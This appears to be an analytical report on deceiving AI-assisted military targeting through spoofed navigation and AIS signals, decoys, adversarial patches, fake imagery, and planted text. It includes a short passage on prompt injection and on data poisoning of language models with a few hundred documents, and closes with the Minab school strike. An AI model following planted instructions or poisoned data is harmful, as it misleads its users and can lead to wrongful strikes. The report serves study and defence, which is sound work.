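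GovAI estimates that most drones will not be able to carry a model that matches today's best for at least another one to three years, assuming current hardware limits and trends in model efficiency continue. The estimate covers only when a drone could physically carry such a model. Making the model fast and dependable enough for combat could take longer.

Armed forces probably won't wait for more robust systems. GovAI expects them to field less robust ones in the meantime, especially for non-lethal tasks and in places without civilians or friendly troops. That restriction is sensible, but the information that a place has no civilians comes from upstream and, like any other report, can be outdated or wrong.

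A frontier model on board would still have only the video and whatever staff had loaded before launch. While jamming blocked the link, it couldn't retrieve the original intercept or question the witness again. But if staff gave it the reason for the strike and the date of the observation, as well as a place and a type, it could compare these with the scene. A report that the truck had delivered ammunition that morning would look doubtful if the truck had a week's snow on its bonnet and no tracks behind it.

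## How false inputs mislead these systems

Out-of-date reports, wrong coordinates and mistaken labels arise by accident, but an enemy can also cause them on purpose. Spoofing means feeding a system false data that looks genuine, such as a radio signal that imitates one from a navigation satellite. A wooden rocket launcher in a field or an invented social media post can mislead a system in much the same way.

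Armies have repeatedly deceived each other's people and guidance systems in war, but deception designed for AI, such as a pattern that hides a car from recognition software, has so far worked only in experiments. According to *SABER*, a programme description from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, nobody has demonstrated such attacks in operational settings, so the risks to AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". DARPA has hired Lockheed Martin and BAE Systems to look for weaknesses in ground and air systems that could enter service within one to three years, according to Military and Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*. Ordinary decoys don't depend on weaknesses peculiar to AI, though, and may fool software just as well as they fool people.

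### Position signals

A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position by comparing how long signals take to arrive from several satellites. Jamming drowns out these signals and leaves the receiver unable to calculate a position. Spoofing imitates them, so the receiver calculates a wrong position that looks normal. A drone can then fly to the wrong place even if it has the correct coordinates of its target, such as an oil terminal.

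Ukraine uses spoofing against the Shahed, an Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia launches in large numbers. *Lost and spoofed* (Vakulina, 2024) reports that Russia launched 110 Shaheds and decoy drones in one night around the start of December 2024. Ukraine shot down 52 and listed 50 as "lost", meaning they neither fell to air defences nor reached their targets. On one night in early October, 23 of 105 were lost.

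Jamming or engine trouble, rather than spoofing, could account for some lost drones. Better evidence comes from Belarus, where an independent monitoring group counted 9 stray drones in July 2024 and 151 in November. Russia launched over 2,500 Shahed-type drones that month, so about 6% of them ended up over a friendly country, where Russia had no obvious reason to send them.

Ukrainian drones have gone astray too, crashing in all three Baltic states between 23 and 25 March 2026. One hit the chimney of a power plant in Estonia. *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* (2026), from the Polish think tank OSW, considers it likely that they were heading for Russian oil ports and that Russian electronic warfare sent them off course. Latvia's prime minister and defence minister resigned in May after more stray drones entered the country, according to the Associated Press'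 *Stray Ukrainian drones over Europe as Kyiv targets Russian oil exports* (2026). Novaya Gazeta Europe's *At least 24 drone incidents recorded in Baltic states* (2026) covers both Russian and Ukrainian drones since the start of 2025 and notes that their origin is often hard to establish.

Lithuania's foreign minister says Russia is "deliberately" redirecting Ukrainian drones into Baltic airspace. That is possible, but the crashes alone don't show where Russia wanted the drones to go. Russia also has an obvious reason to protect its ports, which are close to Estonia and Finland, so a drone that loses its way there is already near a NATO country.

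Spoofing aimed at drones can also corrupt reports from civilians. In 2024 Ukrainians posted screenshots of map apps that placed them inside Russia or Belarus. Ukraine's General Staff warned that electronic warfare against air attacks could disrupt phones' clocks and locations. A report sent to the eVorog chatbot during an air alert could therefore contain false coordinates even if the sighting was honest and the sender's identity was verified. The sources consulted for this report do not document such a case.

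### Ship and aircraft broadcasts

AIS normally takes a ship's position from satellite navigation, so one spoofed signal can put a wrong position on the ship's own screen and on the screens of everyone who picks up its broadcast. Software that compared the ship's navigation log with its AIS track would find that they agree, because both would contain the same wrong position.

Navigation interference made ships appear in false locations in and around the Strait of Hormuz after the United States and Israel attacked Iran in 2026. An early count found about 1,100 affected ships, according to Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference Complicates Navigation as Hormuz Shipping Disruption Deepens*. Within two weeks the interference had reached thousands, according to Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens*. Supertankers appeared to circle on dry land,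 and container ships seemed to drift through a nuclear power plant. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas, told the magazine he was "quite certain" that Iran was responsible.

Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* describes false tracks that looked entirely plausible, which made them harder to recognise as errors than a tanker on a runway. The investigation began with AIS tracks that showed nine Swedish naval vessels on manoeuvres in February 2021. The Swedish navy confirmed that the positions were false. The signals shared an unusual pattern, and a search for it found suspect tracks for nearly 100 warships, mostly American and European, between August 2020 and July 2021.

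The investigators compared the tracks of 15 of these ships with satellite images taken at the right time and place, and none of the images showed the ship. Images showed the same ships when their tracks looked normal, which makes the 15 cases convincing. No satellite image covered many of the other tracks, so those remain only suspected fakes. The proven fakes included the tracks of six large warships off Ireland, one of them the British aircraft carrier HMS Queen Elizabeth.

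A case from the Black Sea came closer to a confrontation. On 18 and 19 June 2021, AIS showed the British destroyer HMS Defender sailing from Odesa to the Russian naval base in occupied Sevastopol, while a live webcam showed the ship still in port. On 23 June the Defender did sail through waters off Crimea that Russia claims, and Russian forces said they fired warning shots and dropped bombs in its path. No evidence links the false track to that response, but a false track in the same waters could have reached people who were already prepared to shoot. Global Fishing Watch doesn't know who made the tracks or why.

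BIMCO's *Industry Guidance on the Safe Management of Vessel Transit* (2026), written for ships passing through the Strait of Hormuz, warns that attackers have placed false AIS contacts near ships' course lines to make crews turn or change speed. These contacts would deceive sailors, not targeting staff. Aircraft broadcasts can be forged in the same way, but no source consulted describes a false aircraft track that led to an attack.

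### Physical decoys

In August 2022, The Washington Post reported that Ukraine had built wooden copies of American rocket launchers such as HIMARS. Russian drones spotted the copies and transmitted their locations to ships in the Black Sea. Within a few weeks, Russia had fired at least 10 Kalibr cruise missiles at the copies.

That number comes from an unnamed Ukrainian official, although the newspaper saw photographs of the decoys. Russia's announcements give it some support. One American diplomat remarked that Russia had claimed to hit more HIMARS than the United States had sent, while the Pentagon said all 16 were accounted for. Russia has exaggerated its successes before, so some of its false claims may not be due to decoys.

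The people fooled by the decoy rocket launchers were watching drone video, but recognition software might have done no better, because the builders tried to make the decoys look more like rocket launchers than anything else.

Decoys can outnumber real weapons among the targets a drone finds, because armies want the enemy to see decoys. Suppose an army hides 10 launchers and leaves 20 wooden copies in the open. If enemy drones find 20% of the launchers and 60% of the copies, they will report 14 apparent launchers, 12 of which are copies. Even if the software gives each of the 14 a confidence score of 99%, it would still aim six of every seven missiles at copies.

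Decoys weaken the argument that a weapon can be trusted to recognise howitzers and launchers because few civilians own them. Hitting a decoy in an empty field mainly wastes a missile. If the decoy is next to a farmhouse, the attack can kill the people inside, even though the software did not mistake a civilian object for a target.

Iran appears to have used decoys widely in 2026. American intelligence could not tell how many real launchers and other weapons the United States had destroyed, according to The Week's *Iran repairs bombed missile launchers, silos in just hours* (2026), an Indian summary of a New York Times report. i24NEWS's *Iran retains significant missile capability despite weeks of US-led strikes*, based on the same report, adds that many of the places struck are believed to have held dummy installations. By then the Pentagon had announced more than 11,000 targets struck, a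 total in which every dummy hit counts as a success.

### Patterns that confuse recognition software

Researchers have tried to hide real vehicles from recognition software with specially designed printed patterns called adversarial patches. A person still sees a car, but the pattern interferes with the features the software relies on, which lowers its confidence score.

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports a test in which patterns designed to mislead detection software were placed on or around three civilian cars, filmed from heights of about 40 and 60 metres. The patterns reduced an older detection program's confidence to between 20% and 75% of its normal level. A car that normally scores 0.9 would then score between about 0.18 and 0.67, and the program would miss it if that score fell below the minimum it accepts.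 The researchers had complete knowledge of the program, which an enemy would rarely have.

Part of the drop may come from covering the car, whatever the pattern. In Woo and Lee's computer simulations, a random pattern on the roof cut confidence by 29%, compared with 73% for the designed one. Their outdoor measure compares cars with and without a pattern, so it includes the effects of both the covering and the design.

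Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, subtracted the effect of a control of the same size. In simulation, their patterns then added at most 2.6 percentage points to the failure rate of any of the four detectors they tested. Printed versions had no detectable effect, but the physical test could rule out only success rates above about 13%, so it could not exclude the 12% predicted in simulation. Shrestha and colleagues also cite earlier work by Hartnett and colleagues, who concluded that the real-world threat might be lower than people had thought.

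An army that wants to hide a truck today would probably do better with a camouflage net, which doesn't require knowing the enemy's software.

### False posts and synthetic images

During the 2026 war, the state-aligned Tehran Times posted "before" and "after" satellite images of an American radar that Iran had supposedly destroyed in Qatar. *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* (Chopra, 2026) reports that the fake was an AI-altered Google Earth image of a base in Bahrain. The same cars stood in the same places in both pictures. DW's *Fact check* (2026) dates the original image to February 2025 and reports that the post had more than 950,000 views.

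Iran did attack the base in Bahrain, and authentic satellite images show the damage. An analyst who checked only whether the base had been hit would have found good evidence that it had, but the fake image would still have been useless for determining what the attack destroyed.

Chopra also describes an AI-generated image that seemed to show that American or Israeli jets had bombed an aircraft painted on the ground. Anyone who believed the image was real would have concluded that the attackers had fallen for a decoy.

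In a third deception, which DW uncovered, an account on X posed as MizarVision, a real Chinese satellite-intelligence company, and posted fake pictures of burning oil tanks in Qatar. MizarVision doesn't publish on X. An analyst who grades the source by its logo would credit the fake with the real company's record, and may give a B for reliability to a report that deserves an F. Such fakes are more useful when genuine commercial images are limited, because they can fill the gap.

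These images reached many people, but no source consulted shows that any of them entered a targeting system or that a commander acted on one.

### Planted text and poisoned data

Language models read text that anyone can publish. If enough web pages repeat a false claim, a model may include it in a summary as fact. In an attack called prompt injection, planted text contains instructions, which the model may follow as if its user had written them.

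Estimates of how often chatbots repeat false claims differ. In early 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten chatbots about claims from the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found Russian disinformation in only about 5% of the answers from four chatbots. They concluded that chatbots mainly cited such sites on subjects that reliable sources had barely covered. Both tests used models that are now old, but this explanation matters for targeting, because hardly any reliable source will have written about how one building in an occupied village is used.

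Data poisoning means planting false examples in the data a model learns from. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) found that 250 documents were enough to make models of very different sizes produce nonsense whenever a certain phrase appeared. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Making a model produce nonsense is also much cruder than making it repeat a specific false claim about a specific place.

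Recognition software for drones could be vulnerable too, since Ukrainian companies can collect training images from social media. An enemy could publish mislabelled pictures, but they would affect the software only if developers selected them and kept the wrong labels. According to DARPA, nobody has yet practically demonstrated data poisoning on a deployed military system. Maven's users can already ask language models about files they upload, so planted text could reach the models, but no source consulted documents a case in which it affected the choice of a target.

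### One false report on its way to a target list

Suppose somebody posts a picture of soldiers unloading boxes at the gate of a printing works, with the caption "new barracks". The soldiers are synthetic, but the gate is real. The record might change as follows:

| Stage | What the record contains | What a user can no longer see |
|---|---|---|
| Post | Picture, caption, account and time of posting | How somebody made the picture |
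| Analyst's report | "Soldiers at the printing works", graded F6 | The picture itself, unless the report links to it |
| Fused estimate | "Military use: 94%" | How many original observations there were |
| Map | An outlined building labelled "barracks" | The grade and the date |
| Target list | Name, coordinates and proposed weapon | Any reason for doubt |

The analyst will probably check the picture's location and get it right, because the gate matches the satellite image and the street map. But the match confirms only that the building exists.

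Next, a local news site and a second account repeat the post. If nobody recognises these as copies, the estimate can rise from 20% to 94%, and anyone who receives only that score cannot see where the reports came from. Staff also cannot trace a target back to its sources if the target list contains only coordinates.

Repetition can then become harder to detect. The high score prompts staff to order a satellite image, which shows six vans in the yard. A printing works also has vans, so the image should barely change the estimate. But the order calls the building a barracks, and the interpreter reports "military vehicles". This report comes from another sensor and another person, who may never have seen the post. Software that looks for copies of the picture won't detect the connection, even though the interpreter would probably have written "vans" if the post had never existed.

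A munition sent to the coordinates will hit the building. The damage report will then list the target as destroyed, and staff may count the strike as a success. If they also use that result to grade their sources, it will raise the rating of the account that posted the fake.

No source consulted documents a planted post that travelled this whole route, but parts of it have happened with less serious data. In 2019 and 2020, somebody running simulated sailing races fed the boats' invented positions into a public AIS site. Global Fishing Watch says such sites pass data to other providers and to subscription ship-monitoring services. A customer who compared two of those services could easily have taken matching positions as confirmation that the boats were there.

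A determined enemy might create matching false detections instead of relying on copies. Walter and colleagues found that such detections in AIS, radar and camera data could still fool a basic fusion system.

### What deceivers want to achieve

The evidence is strongest for deception meant to waste weapons. The military analyst Rob Lee told The Washington Post that a cruise missile fired at a wooden launcher in a field can no longer be used against a city. The Ukrainian official had a motive to exaggerate the number of missiles, but the tactic is old. According to the Post, Yugoslav forces used mock tanks against NATO in the Kosovo war.

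Decoys also help hide real targets. If staff record a decoy as a destroyed launcher, they may stop looking for the real one, which is why uncertainty about Iran's remaining launchers helped Iran. Spoofing protects targets more directly, by leading the drone away from them. The drones over Belarus are strong evidence that it works. The evidence that printed patterns can hide a vehicle from a military system is much weaker.

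The evidence is weakest for deception meant to redirect force onto civilians or the attacker's own side. Drones have ended up in the wrong countries, but that doesn't establish what the people who interfered with them intended. John Hardie of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, thinks Russian drones may drift into Belarus because of the way spoofing works, not because Ukraine chose to send them there. The false AIS tracks showed 11 warships from NATO and allied countries in Russian or disputed waters, and two Russian warships in Ukrainian and Polish waters. The tracks could have served as a pretext for an attack, but they could also have been a test or an attempt to make people distrust AIS.

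No source consulted documents a case in which an army bombed civilians because someone planted a false target. Causing such a strike would be harder than tricking an army into wasting a missile, because the false report would also have to get past no-strike lists and reviewers who know the area. But such a case could easily stay hidden, because to disclose it, the army would have to admit it was fooled, and the deceiver would have to admit causing the deaths.

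## How far cross-checking sources protects against deception

Russia has painted silhouettes of bombers onto its runways, according to Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space*. In a satellite image taken from directly above, one might pass for an aircraft, but a radar would get no echo from a fuselage. A decoy that worked against both would need the right shape and enough metal, which would cost more than paint. The main argument for cross-checking is that a deceiver has to produce convincing false evidence for every additional source.

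If an enemy has a 10% chance of fooling each of three sources, and the sources fail independently, the chance of fooling all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. But if half of each 10% comes from a single trick that fools all three at once, that chance rises to about 5%, fifty times as high, even though each source is as reliable as before. The argument for cross-checking therefore assumes that whatever fools one source will not also fool the others.

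### When sources fail together

Ship positions are often not independent of one another, because one false navigation signal can shift the AIS position of every ship in range. In *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026) searched the tracks of more than 367,000 vessels from the winter of 2024–25 for ships that reported impossible movements at the same time and place. They found 31 persistent hotspots, at least 22 of them with strong evidence of spoofing.

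The error was shared by many ships, which also made the interference easier to find, because a faulty transponder affects only one. But the method detects crude errors, such as positions on land or speeds over 60 knots, so it would miss smaller and smoother displacements.

A single source can also mislead several news outlets. Der Spiegel, Die Zeit and Süddeutsche Zeitung all published AI-generated images that reached them through an Iranian agency network, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*. An analyst who found the same image in all three reputable outlets would still be relying on one unreliable source.

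Even when two sensors are independent, the software may rely almost entirely on one of them. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five systems that combine a car's camera with its radar, corrupting one sensor's data at a time. Moderate damage to the camera images caused severe errors even though the radar data were intact, because the systems depended mainly on the camera. False radar data did less harm, partly because the systems often filtered them out.

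Researchers have studied this weakness much less than attacks on single sensors. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on self-driving vehicles' perception and found that only a few examined fusion. It warns that an attacker can target the step that reconciles conflicting readings. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) edited camera and laser-scanner data so that both showed an object that didn't exist. The software accepted the object in 342 of 400 scenes, but the study did not test the attack on physical sensors.

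### A test with camera, radar and AIS

Walter and colleagues provide the most relevant measurements for open sources because their system checks AIS, a public broadcast, against a camera and a radar. They used the Bauza, an uncrewed boat that the University of Plymouth operates remotely. Between 2022 and 2024 they recorded its camera, radar and AIS displays at sea, labelled the recordings by hand and trained a recognition model for each source. They also demonstrated attacks and defences at sea, but their performance figures come from controlled experiments in which they inserted the false signals themselves.

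Each model gives every object it detects a confidence between 0 and 1. The system then makes three checks: whether another source shows the same kind of object, whether the positions match, and whether details such as the ship's size agree. Passing a check adds a fixed amount to the confidence, and failing it subtracts the same amount:

final score = model's confidence ± check 1 ± check 2 ± check 3

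The system raises scores below 0 to 0 and lowers scores above 1 to 1. Suppose each check adds 0.3 if the ship passes and subtracts 0.3 if it fails, and the AIS model detects a ship with a confidence of 0.8. If the ship passes all three checks, it scores 1. If it passes only one, it scores 0.5, and if it fails all three, it scores 0. Developers choose the size of the adjustments, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean there is a 50% chance that the ship exists. The system shows the score to a remote operator, who decides what to do, rather than blocking suspicious objects itself.

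The study measures success by "loss", the gap between the score and the truth. A false ship should score 0, so a score of 0.7 is an error of 0.7. The headline results average the squared error (0.49 in this example) over many scenes. A 35% reduction in loss therefore doesn't mean 35% fewer attacks succeeded.

| Test | Loss without the checks | Loss with the checks | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.171 | 0.121 | 29% |
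| Altered pixels that create false AIS and radar detections | 0.499 | 0.323 | 35% |
| Patch that fools the camera model | 0.254 | 0.000 | 100% |
| One false AIS or radar contact | 0.513 | 0.000 | 100% |
| Three false contacts | 0.645 | 0.514 | 20% |
| Five false contacts | 0.622 | 0.444 | 29% |

Walter and colleagues report reductions of "up to" 35% for the altered pixels and "up to" 100% for patches and spoofing. For spoofing, the 100% applies only to a single false contact. With three, the false contacts still scored 0.69 on average, compared with 0.80 without the checks. The researchers suggest that more contacts give the checks more information. That fits the improvement from three contacts to five, but not the much larger decline from one to three. False contacts may sometimes have seemed to confirm one another, although the experiment didn't test this.

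The patch fooled only the camera model. No radar or AIS contact matched the false object, so the object's score fell to zero. Retraining the camera model on examples of such patches reduced the loss by only 22%.

JPEG compression, a simpler defence that removes fine detail from the image, did better against altered pixels, cutting the loss by 61%. However, its results varied more, and it can erase a small boat in the distance. With the three checks, the average score of a false object fell from 0.69 to 0.54, a score that could still mislead an operator.

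The team added the size comparison because coordinated false detections had fooled a basic fusion system. An object identified as a tanker in AIS data shouldn't appear as small as a buoy on radar. But this check can catch a deception only if its details conflict.

### From a civilian boat to a military target

The same principle applies to military targeting, where staff can compare a launcher's reported size with its size in a satellite image, or check a photograph against radar. DSIAC's *Detecting and Defending Against Malicious Attacks to Ship Sensors*, from an American defence information centre, also recommends combining different kinds of sensor so crews can still follow events when some sensors are degraded.

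The percentages don't carry over to targets on land. Large merchant ships must broadcast AIS and normally show up on radar, so a missing signal is suspicious. Nobody expects an army truck to broadcast its position, and a real barracks may appear in only one source. The Bauza's sensors also observed the same water at the same time, while targeting staff may have to compare Monday's post with Wednesday's satellite image, and the two may conflict only because the truck moved in between.

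A more basic difference is what the sensors can confirm. Radar can show that a ship exists, which is what the Bauza's operator needs to know. With a suspected barracks, as with the printing works, more sensors can confirm that the building is there, but the claim about soldiers still rests on one online post.

False detections are also more dangerous in targeting than in navigation. A boat can steer around a nonexistent obstacle, usually with little harm, but an army that attacks a nonexistent target may kill people at that location.

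### Authenticated signals

A receiver can also check who sent a signal. Since July 2025, Europe's Galileo satellites have offered a service called OSNMA, which adds a digital signature to the navigation message. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) reports that all newly registered trucks and buses in the EU must now have equipment that can use it. The centre acknowledges that the service does not prevent spoofing or protect against jamming.

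OSNMA authenticates only the content of Galileo's messages, not their arrival times, which a receiver also uses to calculate its position. *GalSAS-SDR-SIM* (2026) explains that a genuine message retransmitted with false timing can therefore still mislead a receiver. Galileo is developing another service to authenticate the part of the signal that receivers use for timing. EUSPA, the EU's space agency, began testing it in December 2025 and planned to extend it to nearly all the satellites in 2026, according to its *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* (2025). For now, the terms of use in the EU's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) rule out relying on OSNMA alone where human life is at stake.

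AIS is less protected because it has no such check on senders. *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (2026) examines a way to recognise each transmitter by small imperfections in its radio signal. This could expose an impostor, but neither it nor a digital signature would reveal that a genuine ship's navigation receiver had accepted a false position.

Lighthouse authorities in Britain and Ireland have tested such signatures in live broadcasts, according to *Authenticating AIS and VDES* (2026) from IALA, the international body for navigation aids. VDES, a newer system designed to include authentication, should enter the international rules on 1 January 2028, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). But carrying it instead of AIS will be optional, as DNV's *IMO MSC 111* notes, so unauthenticated AIS will probably remain common for years.

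### Signed images and traced copies

For images, the main standard is C2PA, which attaches a signed record of who or what made a picture and how people have edited it. If somebody alters the record, the signature no longer matches. Microsoft helped found the coalition behind the standard, but Microsoft researchers stress in *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) that a valid record doesn't prove the content is true. For example, a photograph of a wooden decoy rocket launcher can carry a valid record.

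The value of the signature also depends on the device. *Signing Right Away* (2025) points out that signing software can't verify that an image came from the camera, so it will also sign a fabricated one. Young and colleagues conclude that conventional offline cameras can't give high confidence, and they want manufacturers to add secure hardware. Secure hardware doesn't guarantee that the signer is honest, however. According to *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026), national cybersecurity agencies acknowledge that legitimate organisations can sign misleading claims.

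Many pictures from a war zone will have no signed record, because the phone never made one or somebody took a screenshot. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) recommends adding a watermark, which may survive copying and lead back to the full record. It treats an image without a record as one of unresolved origin rather than as a fake. The resident who filmed tanks beside the village school would probably have used an ordinary phone, and the analyst would probably have received a copy.

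Analysts can still trace copies to the earliest version and compare it with older, independent records. Experts exposed the Tehran Times' fake radar picture this way, according to Ynetnews' *Not just missiles and jets*.

Cross-checking only works if genuine images are available. Early in the 2026 war, Planet Labs lengthened its delay in releasing images of the Middle East from four days to two weeks, The Decoder reports. By 6 April, the company was withholding them from the public indefinitely, according to GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026). American forces have satellites of their own, but outsiders who might have noticed a mistake had fewer images to check.

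### Stopping when sources disagree

A conflict between two sources doesn't show which one is wrong. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing each sensor's reading with what the system predicted from the previous moments, then giving more weight to the sensor that fits. This suits a car, which has to keep driving. An attack can often wait, so staff can treat disagreement as a reason to stop until somebody has looked again, even if they don't know which source is false.

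Suppose staff are considering 100 buildings, 80 of them military. One source correctly identifies 90% of the military buildings but also reports 20% of the civilian ones as military. If staff attack every building that this source reports as military, they hit 72 military buildings and 4 civilian ones. If they also require agreement from an equally accurate, independent source, they hit on average about 65 military buildings and fewer than one civilian building. The requirement prevents about three wrong strikes but also about seven correct ones. If the second source copies the first, staff hit the same 76 buildings as they would with one source.

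An enemy can exploit this rule by making a real launcher look civilian in one source. That may protect the launcher for a while, so staff need a quick way to get another observation.

A munition already in flight can follow the rule only if its instruction defines what counts as a conflict. If the instruction contains only a place and the word "truck", children playing beside a truck there don't count as a conflict.

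### True warnings and the evidence needed to attack

Suppose an army's software ignores every open-source report that has no signature, no graded source and no confirmation. This would keep out many fakes, but it would also keep out a resident's post saying that families are sheltering in a basement. It could also discard public evidence that a building is a school, like the evidence that existed in Minab. The people best able to give such warnings may have only a cheap phone and no record of past reports.

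Young and colleagues warn that people may dismiss authentic images for lacking provenance. They also describe "reversal" attacks, which make real images look synthetic. An attacker could use one to discredit a true warning.

The Plymouth test suggests that cross-checking can have a similar drawback. In the scenes without an attack, every contact was real, and on average the checks brought the scores closer to the correct value of 1. But the range of errors grew from 0.62 to 0.77, so at least one real contact must have scored 0.23 or less. A real object that only one sensor can detect may look much like a fake.

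Staff can reduce this drawback by requiring stronger evidence to attack than to hold fire. For example, a new post might show pupils in the yard of the building with an estimated 94% chance of military use. The probability of such a post appearing is 0.8 if the building is civilian and 0.2 if it is military. If the post is certainly genuine, it lowers the estimate to 80%. If staff think there is a 30% chance that the enemy planted it, and a planted post would leave the estimate at 94%, the result is about 84% (0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 94%). If they require 90% before they attack, even this doubtful post is enough to stop the strike, provided the software hasn't discarded it.

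The required probability depends on how bad a wrong strike is compared with a missed target. If it is nine times as bad, the expected harms of attacking and holding back are equal at 90%, because 10% × 9 = 90% × 1. If it is 99 times as bad, staff need 99%. Nobody can measure these harms precisely, but any threshold implies a comparison between them. A commander willing to attack at 60% acts as if a wrong strike were at most one and a half times as bad as a missed target.

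An unverified post could be too weak to put a building on a target list but strong enough to suspend an attack while somebody checks. This caution should affect the decision, not the estimate of whether the building has a military use. If software lowers every such estimate without showing this to the user, the user can't distinguish weak evidence from strong evidence that the software has marked down.

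An army could abuse the rule by posting that its barracks is a school. But a barracks will probably still be there tomorrow, so staff have time to check the claim against old satellite images, maps and registers, which are harder to fake after the event. They don't have that time when a launcher is preparing to fire at a city. Waiting could also lead to civilian deaths in the city, so failing to attack a real launcher is much worse than failing to attack a real barracks, and the probability required to attack is lower.

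## The Minab school strike and errors from out-of-date information

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, an American Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. The Tomahawk is a cruise missile that flies to coordinates planners have chosen, not an autonomous weapon. The case is relevant here because the school became a target through a military record that was about ten years out of date, and nobody corrected it as it passed through several organisations and a modern targeting platform.

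American officials said the first strikes on Iran began at 9.45 local time, and the provincial governor said the school was hit an hour later, according to *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). A resident told Amnesty International that at around 10 staff had started calling parents to collect their children.

Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. Minab's prosecutor counted 156, including 120 schoolchildren and 26 teachers, and independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). UN human rights experts put the toll at 168 or more in a July letter to the US government (OHCHR, 2026). Iranian officials had said in March that at least 175 people died (The New York Times, 2026). The highest figure, 182, comes from *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike,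 report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026), which cites Iranian state media for 168 children and 14 teachers. The UN experts give 168 as a minimum total, while Iranian state media give it as the number of children, so somebody may have confused the two. The prosecutor's and the investigators' counts are the most credible because they are the most detailed and nearly agree.

President Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike. Journalists and researchers used open sources to show that a Tomahawk had hit the area around the school, and the United States is the only country in the war that has Tomahawks (Tuquero and Ramirez Uribe, 2026, *Trump blamed Iran for a strike that hit a girls’ school*). A preliminary military investigation also found that American forces were responsible. But the Pentagon has not published its findings, so most of the evidence about how staff chose the target comes from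 officials speaking anonymously to journalists.

### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building was once part of a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials who said the base had probably been on a list of targets that the United States built up over decades and that Central Command maintains. Military lawyers review the list. Experts said the school would have been removed from it if anyone had identified the building as a school.

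Satellite images show when the building changed. The dates below combine analyses by The New York Times and The Washington Post (2026) with an account by Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, which relays a Bloomberg investigation:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2013 | The building and the base are still in one compound |
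| 2013–2016 | A barrier goes up between them, and the school gets its own entrances |
| 2017 | An outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth |
| 2018 | An image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings |
| 2019 | An American analyst notes changes at the site |
| 2022 | More walls separate a neighbouring clinic from the buildings around it |
| February 2026 | The American target record still describes the school building as military |

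The record came from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets. People briefed on the preliminary investigation told The New York Times that officers at Central Command used the agency's outdated data to create the coordinates for the strike. The school was less than 100 yards from the base, according to Air Force Times, but the missile probably hit its intended target rather than missing the base, because the DIA's data labelled the school building itself as a military target.

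Old satellite images don't fully explain the mistake. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a New York Times report that the images were seven years old, but a picture from 2019 would already have shown the wall, the entrances and the playground. If the figure is right, staff had an image that contradicted the label, and either nobody looked at it closely or nobody recognised a school. Albergotti calls the changes subtle, but they would be fairly obvious to somebody comparing a new image with one from 2013. They would be less obvious to somebody who saw only one image and already believed the site was a base.

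One analyst noticed the changes and in 2019 recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the people who planned the strike. The Decoder credits this finding to the Los Angeles Times, while Torpey credits Bloomberg. They are probably describing the same story, because The Decoder says the DIA responded to Bloomberg. According to The New Arab, CNN's sources also said that a separate surveillance tool had picked up the changes but the findings never reached the database. They may be referring to the same note.

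The missing link was not unusual. At least two American intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB, the official target database, according to The Decoder. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. During the war in Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data were 10 or 20 years old.

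The New York Times reports that the DIA had concentrated on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea rather than on Iran's navy. Reviewers looked at the Minab building several times, but nobody updated the database. If the record showed only the date of the last review, each review would have made the old information look newer.

Even slow change produces many errors in a large target list. Suppose, using an invented rate, that 0.5% of the sites on a list become civilian each year and nobody updates their records. After ten years, 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 4.9%, would have changed, which is 49 out of 1,000 targets. If analysts checked every site once a year, no more than about five would be wrong at any time. The real rate would vary by type of target. An office or a barracks at the edge of a town is much more likely to become a school than a missile silo is, so its record needs checking more often.

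### Warnings and missed checks

According to The New Arab, three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly shown users alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials bypassed the alerts for "expediency". The sources said this contributed directly to the strike. Analysts had not finished updating the information before the attack began.

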